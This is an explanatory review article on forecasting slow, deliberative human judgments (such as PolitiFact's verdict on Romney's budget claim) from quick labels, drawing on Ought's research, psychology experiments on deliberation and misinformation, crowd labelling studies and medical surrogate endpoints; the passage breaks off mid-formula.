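# Predicting Slow, Deliberative Human Judgments from Fast Labels

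## What slow judgments and fast labels are, and why one would predict one from the other

Predicting slow judgments is the machine learning problem of forecasting what a person would conclude after long deliberation, when nearly all the data records quick reactions. Some of the judgments that people would most like to automate, such as whether a news story is misleading or whether a research paper is sound, take a person hours to make, but most of the human ratings that train AI systems are made in seconds or minutes.

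Ought, a research organisation that looked for ways to use machine learning in deliberation, opens its project page *Predicting Slow Judgments* with an example that recurs throughout the early work. In May 2012 Mitt Romney, then a candidate for US president, told an interviewer that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state's government, not merely slowed its growth. Anyone can guess in 20 seconds whether this is true. A Republican governor probably trimmed something, but candidates exaggerate, so a sensible guess is near 50%.

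The fact-checking site PolitiFact took longer. For *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*, Jacobson (2012) obtained the state's spending figures from an independent foundation and then had to decide which years to count, because a governor's term does not line up with the fiscal year. Spending rose about 24%, from $22.47 billion to $27.92 billion, between the last budget before Romney had any influence and the last one he influenced. Over a narrower window, it rose 14%. After adjustment for inflation, spending fell about 0.3% over the longer period, so the answer depended partly on what "cut" means. Jacobson used raw dollars because Romney hadn't qualified the claim. He also asked how much credit a governor can take when the other party controls the legislature, consulted six people and rated the claim False. Before PolitiFact rates a claim, according to WRAL's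 *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, the reporter and three editors discuss whether it is literally true, whether it allows another reading and how they treated similar claims before. The editors then vote.

### Definitions

A slow judgment, such as PolitiFact's verdict, is one that a person reaches after long deliberation, which may include research, calculation, experiment and discussion. A fast label is a verdict or reaction that someone gives in seconds or a few minutes, such as the 20-second guess, a quick rating, a click or a thumbs-up.

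The distinction between fast and slow judgments follows *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), the technical report of a joint project between Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In that report, fast judgments take roughly 30 seconds or less, but the boundary depends on the task. When a full evaluation would take hours, an opinion after ten minutes counts as fast. For slow judgments, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides of a 2017 workshop talk by Owain Evans, allowed a person five days to deliberate.

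This distinction resembles the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of the mind into two systems, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. In *Of 2 Minds*, Kahneman describes System 1 as automatic, quick and nearly effortless, and System 2 as the mode that gives attention to effortful mental work. Kahneman is classifying mental processes, whereas Evans and colleagues classify judgments by how long they take and whether they draw on outside information. A judgment can therefore be fast in their sense and still use System 2. Kahneman's examples of System 2 include telling someone your phone number, which takes a few seconds, and his prototype of slow thinking is working out 17 × 24, which plenty of people can do with a pencil in under half a minute. Conversely, a day of fact-checking involves a lot of System 1, since Kahneman lists understanding simple sentences as an automatic activity. Jacobson's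 verdict was also better than a guess partly because it used outside information, such as the Massachusetts budget figures, which Jacobson could not have produced by concentrating harder.

Elapsed time is a practical measure because a researcher can record it without having to establish what went on in the rater's mind. It is also a crude measure, because a person can spend an hour on a question but think about it for only five minutes.

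### What a slow judgment is not

To make the problem precise, Evans imagined a judge, Alice, who gives a probability that Romney's claim is true. She gives 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after a little over five minutes, 25% after nine, and 0% once she has researched the matter fully. Evans wrote *h*(*x*; *t*) for Alice's guess about statement *x* after time *t*, and *h*\*(*x*) for her final verdict. The final verdict is the target, the slow judgment that the system has to predict or satisfy. Guesses from Bob may help, but the target is still Alice's verdict.

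The system therefore has to predict the slow judgment, even when that judgment is wrong. If Alice had finished her research at 90%, the right prediction would have been 90%, and a system that answered 0% would have failed even if every fact-checker agreed with it. This looks perverse, but Evans anticipated the objection and replied, in part, that the supposedly true answers in the data are themselves only expert judgments, some of them wrong. Evans and colleagues later made the same point about PolitiFact, whose ratings they described as an especially slow judgment by an expert. In the case of Romney's budget, a checker as careful as Jacobson who took "cut" to mean a loss of purchasing power could have reached a milder verdict from the same figures.

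Evans also replied that the judgments of real interest depend on preferences, so they may have no true answer. Evans and colleagues give the example of a student who wants video lectures for a thesis on recent Chinese history. The accuracy of a lecture's dates is a matter of fact, but its usefulness also depends on what the student already knows, what the thesis is about and what interests the student. Another student could agree that the lecture is accurate and still have no use for it. Ought's page has a similar example about predicting who will like a new machine-learning paper, since some readers want detailed proofs and others want the idea in words.

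An expert's quick opinion is still a fast label. A doctor's guess at a diagnosis after 30 seconds is a fast label, though probably a much better one than a layman's, while the same doctor's conclusion after a thorough examination is a slow judgment. When Kahneman's chess master sees a strong move without effort, that is a fast label too. A company that replaced its casual raters with specialists but gave each of them half a minute would get better fast labels, but it still wouldn't be collecting slow judgments.

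Slow judgments are different from the outcomes that follow them. Evans and colleagues would like to predict judgments such as a doctor's advice after a full examination and a firm's decision to hire an engineer after a long series of interviews. Whether the patient recovers and whether the engineer does well are outcomes, and good advice sometimes precedes a bad one. Outcomes can also help predict slow judgments. Evans listed advertising revenue and stock prices alongside quick human judgments as signals that are plentiful and related to what people would conclude on reflection. Any such signal becomes a proxy when it replaces the target during training because it is easier to obtain.

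### The cost of a slow label

The main reason to use proxies is that slow judgments take too long to collect in large numbers. Ought estimated that one slow judgment could take five hours of deliberation and research, and Evans and colleagues used the same figure for the fact-checking needed to expose the errors in a single lecture. At five hours each, a million labels would take five million hours, which is a year's work for 2,500 people working 2,000 hours each.

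A million labels at 30 seconds each take about 8,300 hours, or a year of full-time work for four people. A slow judgment takes 600 times as long as a fast one, so 5,000 hours of work produces either 1,000 slow judgments or 600,000 fast ones. Clicks, shares and Likes take almost no extra work to gather, because platforms such as YouTube and Reddit already collect them in their normal business.

Evans and colleagues considered many of these tasks AI-complete, meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence, and they expected bigger datasets to improve performance without solving such tasks. They turned to fast labels because they thought people could usually give a usable answer whenever they were interrupted, and that the answer tended to improve with time. If so, a model might learn more from many fast labels and a few slow ones than from slow labels alone bought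 with the same money.

### From prediction to reward

The simplest use of a learned judgment is to forecast a slow one. Researchers gather a set of questions, collect fast labels on most of them and slow judgments on a few, and fit a model to predict the slow judgments. They then test it on slow judgments that they held back. Fast labels can make up for the scarcity of slow judgments during training. When the model is used, a person's 20-second guess can also serve as an input, so the prediction doesn't have to rely on the question alone.

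Such forecasts are useful even if they are often uncertain, as long as they are calibrated, meaning that statements given an 80% probability turn out right about 80% of the time. Ought wanted systems that stay calibrated on unfamiliar cases, where they could ask a human for guidance or fall back on a known safe action. The stakes here are moderate, since a model that misjudges how Alice would rate a lecture gives her one bad forecast.

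A learned judgment matters more when another system is trained to maximise it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. In a game, the score provides that reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that answering email and running a business have no score, and that the objective exists only in what the user intends. Engineers can instead learn a reward from people, who rate a system's outputs or choose the better of two. They train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the first system until it produces outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

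*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes the same plan for human values in general, which is to ask people many questions about what they want, fit a model to the answers, and optimise an AI system against the model. If people answered every question reliably and accurately, the only remaining doubts would be about the machine learning. It is doubtful that people can do this when they spend half a minute on each answer.

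Suppose two lectures on Chinese history have equally clear sound and equally confident speakers, but one is full of errors. Raters who watch 30 seconds of each give them the same marks. A reward model trained only on those marks learns nothing that favours the accurate lecture. Ten times as many raters would not help, because they would watch the same 30 seconds. The reward model can learn to favour the qualities that did influence the raters, such as clear sound and confidence, and reinforcement learning then produces more of them. Evans and colleagues called this optimising for a subtly wrong objective.

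The researchers raised an obvious objection themselves. Video sites may only want to entertain people and keep them watching, in which case quick reactions predict the real goal quite well. They answered that users sometimes come to learn a subject or to make a business decision, and would then want the lecture they would rate highly after a careful look. Their answer seems right, though in giving it they concede that the fast label may be enough for much of what people watch.

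### Where the problem came from

The idea of building an AI system around slow judgments goes back to 2014, when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also helped develop RLHF, proposed "approval-directed agents". Such an agent estimates how highly a particular person would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, chooses actions by their predicted consequences. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves that the person would call good on reflection, so it misses brilliant moves whose point the person would never see.

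Such an agent needs a constant supply of considered opinions, and people get tired. In the essay *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano suggested a way to need fewer of them. With a powerful enough prediction algorithm, the person would answer a random 1% of questions and the machine would predict their answers to the other 99%. Christiano (2017) sketched a further step, a cycle in which an expert trains a weak agent and the two then think longer together to find better decisions. Interest in training on approval has continued, and Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA, a method that optimises a system's individual actions against a human's sense of whether they are generally good.

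Evans's 2017 talk framed this line of thought as a question about how to use data. The slides cite "Approval Directed Agents" and another of Christiano's essays, "Turning reflection up to 11", as related work, and describe two options. Here *R*\*(*A*) is the approval that action *A* would receive after slow judgment, and *R*c(*A*) is the reward that an easily collected signal assigns to it. The first option is to build an agent that maximises *R*c. This suits standard methods and requires no data that is hard to collect. The agent may do well by *R*\* for a while because the two are correlated, but Evans expected them to diverge eventually. The second option is to keep *R*\* as the objective and use the easily collected signals only as evidence about it.

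Evans preferred to keep *R*\* but saw two obstacles. Slow judgments are hard to predict because they can involve mathematics, scientific experiments and moral deliberation, and there are very few of them to learn from. Evans also required that a system optimising for slow judgments run about as fast as its rival, need a training set of similar size, and not take 20 times as long to train. Otherwise a firm selling a voice assistant would have little reason to give up the signal that is easier to collect.

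## What the extra hours add to a judgment

Thinking took up only part of the hours PolitiFact spent on its verdict on Romney's budget. In the 2017 talk, Evans listed the activities that make a judgment slow: serial reasoning, running experiments, talking to experts, and meta-reasoning, which is mostly deciding what to check next. Research also slows a judgment. Some of these activities add nothing to a judgment until they are finished, which makes it harder to estimate the final verdict from an early guess.

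### What fills the time

In serial reasoning, each step needs the result of the one before. In Ought's project, people answered Fermi questions, which call for back-of-the-envelope estimates. One was whether the weight in pounds of $600 worth of quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328 million. Six hundred dollars is 2,400 quarters. At 5.67 grams each, they weigh about 13.6 kilograms, or 30 pounds. Canada covers roughly 3.85 million square miles, so the product is about 116 million and the answer is yes. Nobody can work out the weight before counting the coins, so extra people are a poor substitute for extra time. If ten people have ten seconds each, all ten may count the coins without any of them getting to the step of estimating Canada's area.

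People can hurry through a chain of steps, but they make more mistakes. The preprint *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* describes an experiment in which people learned how neighbouring variables in a simple causal model were related, then made predictions about every pair of variables. One group had five seconds per answer. The results suggest that hurried people still reason step by step but accept a higher error rate at each step. In principle, these errors compound. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 60% of the time, compared with about 35% for someone who gets each step right 90% of the time. In the experiment, though, time pressure and the distance between variables barely interacted, so it offers little evidence that the errors compound.

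Thinking longer doesn't give people facts they never learned. In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, participants gave a gut-feeling estimate and then a considered one to questions such as how many smartphone users there are in Dhaka. Many didn't know where Dhaka was or how many people lived there. One guessed 10,000, then looked up the population, found it was in the millions, and raised the estimate. Most of that change came from the one number they looked up. When participants couldn't think of a new way to break a question down, they got stuck and often gave a second gut feeling that was only slightly better informed than the first. Ought makes a similar point with a blog headline claiming that the San Juan city council voted unanimously to impeach a mayor who hates Trump. A reader can guess from the tone that something is off, but has to check the record to find out whether the vote took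 place.

Sometimes there is no record to look up, and the person has to produce the evidence. A doctor who looks at a sore throat often cannot tell whether bacteria or a virus caused it. A laboratory culture from a throat swab can settle the question, but it takes a day or two because the bacteria need time to grow. Thinking harder does not shorten that wait, and a model trained on every medical textbook would still lack this patient's result.

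Experts bring facts, but they also know which rule applies to a problem. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, illustrate this with a puzzle about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. People who know this rule may catch the mistake on a second look, while others may only repeat the same faulty reasoning more carefully. Lawson and colleagues tested people's grasp of such rules separately and found that it helped explain their performance beyond their general tendency to reflect. Some people could therefore gain more from a short talk with a statistician than from much longer alone with the puzzle.

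People making a slow judgment also have to choose what to look up, whom to ask and when to stop, and a poor choice can waste the rest of the effort. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), participants used Google to check a false or misleading article which warned that the US faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable news site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so people who copied it from the article mostly found others who shared the article's view. A fact-checker would probably have searched for food supply figures instead.

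### The anytime idea

The case for using fast labels depends on two assumptions, that people can answer whenever they are interrupted and that their answers improve with time. Computer scientists call an algorithm like this "anytime", and Evans and colleagues compared human thinking to one. An interrupted person can nearly always give an answer of the right kind, since someone with no idea can say 50%. The second assumption is harder to justify. In the notation of Evans's talk, the gap |*h*(*x*; *t*) − *h*\*(*x*)| between Alice's guess after time *t* and her slow judgment should shrink as *t* grows.

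Even the invented examples in that talk do not all behave this way. They show Alice's probability that each of four statements is true:

| Statement | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defense votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
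| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alice's guess about Romney improves steadily except for one small setback. Her guess about Rubio hardly moves for five minutes and then jumps, perhaps because she finds the voting record. After nine minutes of thought about Keynesian economics, she is where she began, and her early guesses give no hint of the final judgment. The Sharia claim needs no deliberation. Only the Romney and Rubio rows look much like an anytime algorithm, and fast labels would not help a model predict the judgment on Keynesian economics.

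Evans and colleagues acknowledged an exception of the third kind in a footnote, noting that a person doing a long calculation may have no idea of the answer until they have solved the whole problem. The quarters are a mild example, because a sense of the sizes involved gives some clue. A stronger example is multiplying two ten-digit numbers to find out whether the middle digit of the product is odd, where the person's guess stays at 50% until late in the work.

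A late discovery can do more damage, because the earlier guesses may have moved the wrong way. Suppose a checker spends an hour finding six articles that all report the San Juan vote, becomes 90% confident, and then obtains the council's minutes, which record no such vote. Each article moved the checker further from the final verdict. The Romney case was nearly such a reversal, since adjusting for inflation turned a large rise in spending into a slight fall.

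These cases don't refute the anytime idea if it is a claim about averages. Suppose that at every moment Alice's guess is the best possible forecast of her final verdict given her information. Then the average squared gap between guess and verdict cannot grow as she learns more, because she could always ignore the new information and keep her old guess. The gap can still grow on a particular question. But real people misread evidence and sometimes don't reconsider, so we have to measure whether their guesses improve on average. In Ought's data the guesses did improve on average, but by less than the researchers had expected.

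### Asking the same person twice

Psychologists measure the effect of thinking time with "two-response" experiments, in which a person answers a question as quickly as possible, then sees it again and answers without hurry. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four of these experiments, each with about 100 people. They tested the common assumption that people who reason correctly begin with a tempting wrong answer and then correct it.

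Some of the problems concerned base rates. In one, a group contains 995 IT technicians and five boxers, and someone picked at random from it is described as "strong". The description suggests a boxer, but a technician is more likely given the numbers. Other problems were syllogisms with a believable conclusion that does not follow, such as "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." One experiment told people to give their first answer at once. Another allowed three seconds, about as long as people in a separate test needed just to read the problem and click. A third made people memorise a pattern of dots while they gave their first answer, to use up the mental capacity that deliberation requires, and the fourth combined the dots with the deadline. The second answer had no time limit, though in the fourth experiment people still had to remember the dots while giving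 it.

Most people kept their first answer. On base-rate problems where intuition and logic conflicted, they went from wrong to right in 10.1% of cases and from right to wrong in 3.2%. On the syllogisms, the figures were 6% and 3.6%. Rethinking therefore raised accuracy by about seven percentage points on the base-rate problems and a little over two on the syllogisms. People were wrong both times in 57% of the base-rate cases and 48% of the syllogisms. When the final answer was right, the first had also been right 75% of the time for base rates and 88% for syllogisms.

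Lucky guessing doesn't explain the early correct answers. On control problems where intuition and logic agreed, people were right both times in 90% of the base-rate cases and 73% of the syllogisms, much more often than on the conflict problems. Random clicking would have produced equal accuracy on both kinds. It is harder to rule out that some people deliberated within three seconds. De Neys (2023) concedes in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that no deadline can exclude this, since the theory doesn't specify how many seconds intuition lasts. The review finds the same pattern in moral dilemmas and in choices between selfishness and sharing. In all three areas, people do correct their answers after deliberating, but rarely.

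Hurrying people seems to affect their judgments more than slowing them down does. Lawson and colleagues gave 1,706 people a range of statistical puzzles and compared a hurried group and a slowed group with one that worked at its own pace. Hurrying clearly reduced accuracy, from 62% to 52% correct according to De Neys, but there was only equivocal evidence that slowing down helped slightly. People working at their own pace had apparently already taken most of the time that was useful to them. Earlier studies that compared only fast with slow may therefore have mistaken the harm of rushing for a benefit of reflection.

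In the Bago and De Neys experiments, participants who were less sure of their first answer tended to spend longer on the second and were more likely to change it, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. De Neys sees a puzzle in the usual account, in which people start thinking slowly when they notice that their intuition is wrong. To notice the error, they would already need to have worked out the right answer. Bago and De Neys suggest that people have competing intuitions from the start, and that the outcome depends on the intuitions' relative strength. If so, whether people deliberate depends largely on a quick feeling of doubt, and they are least likely to reconsider the mistakes they feel confident about.

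More recent work also casts doubt on the idea that deliberation is a separate kind of thinking. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) report an experiment in which 128 people made 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, they saw the predictions of four experts and how often each expert had been right. Half were told to decide spontaneously and half to take their time. The deliberate group's choices came closer to the answers that probability theory recommends. Yet the same model fitted best for most people in both groups. In this model, people weigh all the evidence at once until it settles into a coherent picture. The deliberate group showed no shift towards step-by-step rules.

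In all these tasks, the screen already showed everything a person needed, except perhaps the relevant rule. That may be why a second look changed so little. Judging news headlines is closer to the kind of judgment that interested Ought, because readers can compare a headline with what they know about the world.

### True and false headlines

Psychologists disagree about whether deliberating on political claims helps people find the truth or makes them more partisan by helping them defend their side. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested both views on 1,012 online participants, after a trial in which 623 others read politically neutral headlines. Each of the 1,012 judged whether 16 headlines from social media were accurate. Half the headlines were false, and the true and false headlines were each split evenly between those that suited Republicans and those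 that suited Democrats. Participants first had to answer within seven seconds, the average reading time in an earlier test, while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked to answer again.

With time to think, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. They were more likely to believe headlines that suited their party, and this bias was the same size in their first and second answers. This is fairly good evidence against the view that thinking makes people more partisan, at least for headlines. The researchers note that the participants were not a representative sample and that belief in the false headlines was low to begin with.

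A comparison group answered each headline only once, with no time limit. On headlines that went against their politics, they told true from false better than people giving a second answer, and the trial with neutral headlines had shown a similar effect. Giving a quick answer seems to have anchored the later one. Anyone who collects fast and slow judgments from the same person, as Ought did, therefore risks altering the slow judgment by asking for the fast one. Two-response experiments could also understate how much deliberation would change a person's opinion if nobody had asked for it early.

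The benefit of time also appears outside the laboratory. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent news to 110 people's phones three times a day for two weeks, soon after it was published. Some items were genuine, some were paraphrases, and some contained false information inserted by a language model. Half the time, at random, the item disappeared after seven seconds, but people always had unlimited time to rate it. The limit raised accuracy ratings of false news by 0.22 on a five-point scale and did not significantly change ratings of true news. Unlimited time to reflect did not make up for the lost reading time, perhaps because people can't reconsider details they never took in.

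### When research makes the verdict worse

Participants in the headline experiments were not supposed to look anything up. When Aslett and colleagues let people search online, more of them believed false news. The researchers sent popular articles, mostly within two or three days of publication, to ordinary Americans and to six professional fact-checkers, and treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the correct answer. In the first of five experiments, they encouraged only some of the 3,006 participants to search online before judging. Searching raised the share of false or misleading articles that people rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%.

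In the second experiment, the same people rated articles before and after a search. Of those who had correctly rated an article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their rating to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to false or misleading. Bago and De Neys had found that people who changed their minds mostly moved towards the right answer, but here they mostly moved away from it. The effect was about as large three to six months after publication, when fact-checks might have appeared, and for articles about COVID-19 during the pandemic.

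In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points, mostly among people whose results included unreliable news sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe the articles than people who hadn't searched. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little except low-quality pages that agree with one another. Publishers of false stories copy from each other and use distinctive phrases, while reliable outlets often don't cover those stories. When people pasted in an article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with less digital literacy were more likely to search this way.

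This explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers randomly assigned people to search, but not to the results they got, and the people who got poor results may have differed from the rest. Searching also increased belief in true articles in several of the experiments. Belief in true news rose more than belief in false news when people who searched were compared with a separate group who didn't, but less when the same people judged an article before and after searching. Searching thus seems to have made people more likely to believe whatever they were checking, without consistently helping them tell true from false.

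The two sets of results are compatible. In the headline experiments, people with more time compared a claim with what they already knew, much of which was sound. In the search experiments, they added new evidence, which often came from the same sort of source as the claim. Professional fact-checkers assessed the same articles soon after publication and judged them false or misleading, so a sound verdict was possible at the time. The other participants probably lacked skill in deciding where to look.

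More research can move a person further from the truth, which complicates the anytime idea. This is less of a problem for prediction as Evans defined it, because the target is Alice's own final verdict. If Alice always pastes the headline into Google, a good model of Alice should predict that she will be misled. An accurate prediction would not settle whether her verdict deserves any authority.

### Seconds, minutes and days

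Nearly all of this evidence compares judgments made in seconds with judgments made in minutes, or in slightly more seconds. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* set a six-second limit in one experiment on headlines, when unhurried people in a pilot had taken a median of 6.9 seconds. Forst and Glöckner excluded decisions that took more than a minute from their analysis of response times. By the 30-second standard of Evans and colleagues, many of the "deliberate" answers in this literature are fast labels. Ought's own experiment gave people a few minutes at most.

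It is hard to say in which direction this misleads. The small gains from a second look could mean that people have little to add after the first minute, or only that the puzzles left them nothing to find out. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* reports that people rate deliberation above intuition, so they evidently expect it to help, but this is evidence about what they value and not about how well deliberation works over a week. Aslett and colleagues came closest to studying real research, but they used the fact-checkers' verdicts only as an answer key and did not track how the fact-checkers reached them. None of these experiments had participants wait for a test result or consult a specialist. A study that followed people through the five days of deliberation described in Evans's talk could take a working week per person for each question.

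## What fast labels can and cannot reveal about a slow judgment

Few people can spend days on each question, so most of the data for predicting slow judgments must be fast labels. How much these labels help depends on why they differ from the slow judgment. Collecting more labels removes some of the differences but not others.

### The prediction problem

Evans and colleagues write *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) for the probability that person *u* assigns to question *q* at time *t*. This extends the notation of Evans's talk from Alice to any number of people. Time takes three values: 0 for a fast judgment, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a slow one. The training data contains judgments of all three kinds, though most have small *t*. The test contains only slow ones. If *ĥ* is the algorithm's prediction and *T* is the set of question-and-person pairs in the test, the algorithm should make this average as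 small as possible:

(1/|*T*|) Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]²

The formula does not include fast labels, so an algorithm that predicted every 20-second guess perfectly would not score better unless this also improved its predictions of slow judgments. Squaring the error also discourages unjustified confidence. If Alice will end at either 0% or 100% and the algorithm has no idea which, predicting 50% always gives a squared error of 0.25, while predicting one extreme gives either 0 or 1, an average of 0.5.

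Evans pictured the data as a three-way table, with a row for each question, a column for each person and a sheet for each length of time. The 20-second sheet is the fullest. Later sheets have more and more gaps, and the sheet of final verdicts is almost empty. The task is to fill in that last sheet. Evans called this "3D tensor completion" (a tensor is a table that can have more than two dimensions).

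Machine learning already had methods for similar problems. In collaborative filtering, a company such as Netflix predicts a viewer's missing film ratings from those of viewers with similar tastes. Semi-supervised learning deals with data in which most examples have no label, and weak supervision with data whose labels are noisy or biased. All three fit here because Bob's answers may help to predict Alice's, most questions lack a slow judgment, and the fast labels are imperfect substitutes for it.

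Predicting slow judgments is harder than predicting film ratings in one respect. Netflix predicts missing ratings from ratings of the same kind, but in the three-way table the missing entries are mostly slow judgments and the available ones mostly fast. The algorithm therefore has to learn how the two are related from a few slow judgments. That is easy if fast labels are wrong in the same way on every question, and much harder if they are reliable on most questions and badly misleading on some.

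### Random and shared error

Random error is a difference between a fast label and the slow judgment that varies from person to person and averages out. One labeller misreads a number, another is in a generous mood, and a third clicks the wrong button. Shared error moves most fast labels away from the slow judgment in the same direction. For example, quick raters tend to overrate the confident but error-filled lecture on Chinese history.

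Suppose the slow judgment of some claim is 20%, while quick answers centre on 40% and scatter around that centre with a standard deviation of 25 points. The shared error is 20 points. If *b* is the shared error, *s* is the scatter and the labellers err independently, the average of *n* labels has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

A single label is therefore off by about 32 points (the square root of 20² + 25²). The average of 25 labels is off by about 21 points, and the average of a million is still off by about 20.

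Voting has the same limit. Suppose each labeller has a 70% chance of matching the slow judgment on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. A majority of 25 labellers will match it about 98% of the time. Now suppose 15% of the questions are misleading, and each labeller has only a 30% chance of matching it on those.

| Labellers | Majority right on ordinary questions | Majority right on misleading questions | Majority right overall |
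|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 74% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 84% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 85% |

More labellers cannot lift the overall figure above 85%. On the misleading questions, a bigger crowd is more likely to arrive at the wrong answer. Typically, 17 or 18 of the 25 labellers choose the right answer on an ordinary question, and the same number choose the wrong answer on a misleading one, so someone who sees only the votes can't tell which kind of question it is.

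Researchers can estimate the share of misleading questions to within about seven percentage points by collecting slow, careful judgments on 100 questions chosen at random. That is enough to show that the crowd has a serious problem, but it does not identify the misleading questions outside the sample. Out of 10,000 questions, about 1,500 would be misleading, and the check would have found about 15 of them. To find the rest, the researchers would need some feature that misleading questions have in common. Methods that train on both fast and slow labels try to learn such a feature.

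Real data are less tidy than this example because questions mislead people to different degrees. Whether an error is shared also depends on who does the labelling. If Republicans overrate stories that flatter Republicans and Democrats underrate them, the members of each party share an error, but the two errors can largely cancel out in a balanced crowd. They would not cancel if nine-tenths of the labellers came from one party.

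### Where many fast labels were enough

The best evidence that crowds can stand in for careful checkers comes from research on news. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to 30 minutes. Separately, 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated 20 of the articles, taking about 36 seconds per article. They read only the headline and opening, though half also saw the publisher.

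The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Among people who saw the publisher, the average rating of eight laypeople had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 laypeople the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher. Part of this advantage is an artefact, because averaging three fact-checkers' ratings removes some of their random error. Anyone's ratings will therefore tend to correlate better with the average than with a single fact-checker's ratings.

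The result is still impressive, given that ten laypeople together spend only about six minutes on an article, at a cost of roughly $0.90. Individuals often misjudged headlines, so the crowd did well mainly because its members made different errors. Allen and colleagues also tried keeping only the half of the participants who knew more about politics, or the half who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. With crowds of 26, neither selection significantly improved agreement with the fact-checkers, though each roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Random errors should behave this way, because a large enough crowd averages them out whether or not its members are especially good.

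Given two articles, only one of which most fact-checkers had called true, a crowd of 26 laypeople who saw the publisher rated that one higher 86% of the time, and adding more people barely helped. Errors shared across the crowd would produce this plateau, but so would disagreement among the fact-checkers, and the 86% figure alone is not enough to separate the two explanations. The articles may also have suited the method, because Allen and colleagues dropped those with no factual claim in the headline or opening and could not audit how Facebook had chosen the rest.

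Labellers can work much faster than this if the task is simple. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016), workers watched images flash past at a tenth of a second each and pressed a key whenever they saw, for instance, a dog. People need nearly 0.4 seconds to react, so three or four more images had gone by before they pressed the key. The researchers showed each worker the same images in a different random order. A statistical model then spread the credit for each key press over the images shown about 0.4 seconds earlier and added up the credit from all the workers. The images next to the dog differed from worker to worker, so only the dog image received credit from most of them. If everyone had seen the same order, the same neighbouring images would have received credit every time, and the workers' errors would have been shared instead of random.

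Five hurried workers spent a combined half second on each image, a tenth of the time taken by three workers who set their own pace. Both groups had a precision of 97%, meaning that 97% of the images they picked showed what the researchers had asked for. The hurried workers found 81% of the images they should have found, while the self-paced workers found 96%. Ten hurried workers closed that gap in about a fifth of the time the self-paced workers took. The method also worked for spotting positive tweets, synonyms and articles on a given topic.

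Even the unhurried workers needed less than two seconds per image, so both sets of labels are fast by the standard of Evans and colleagues. The experiment shows that repetition can make up for haste when people can see the answer at a glance. It is weaker evidence about questions such as the one on Romney's budget, where the answer depends on figures that no labeller has seen.

### When a proxy can replace the target

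Fast labels can be useful evidence about a slow judgment without being good enough to replace it. Medical statisticians have worked on this distinction for decades. Finding out whether a drug saves lives can take years, so doctors often look instead at a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which responds sooner.

Fleming and DeMets argue in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that correlation with an outcome is not enough to make a measure a valid surrogate for it. Fleming and Powers give an example in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (2012). Pregnant women with HIV who have a low count of CD4 immune cells are more likely to pass the virus to their babies, but only because a high level of virus in the blood causes both. A drug that raised the cell count late in pregnancy without reducing the virus would not protect the baby.

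The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, Prentice wanted a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate *S* has to predict the true outcome *T*, and it has to capture everything that the treatment *Z* does to *T*. In simplified notation, the second condition is

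P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

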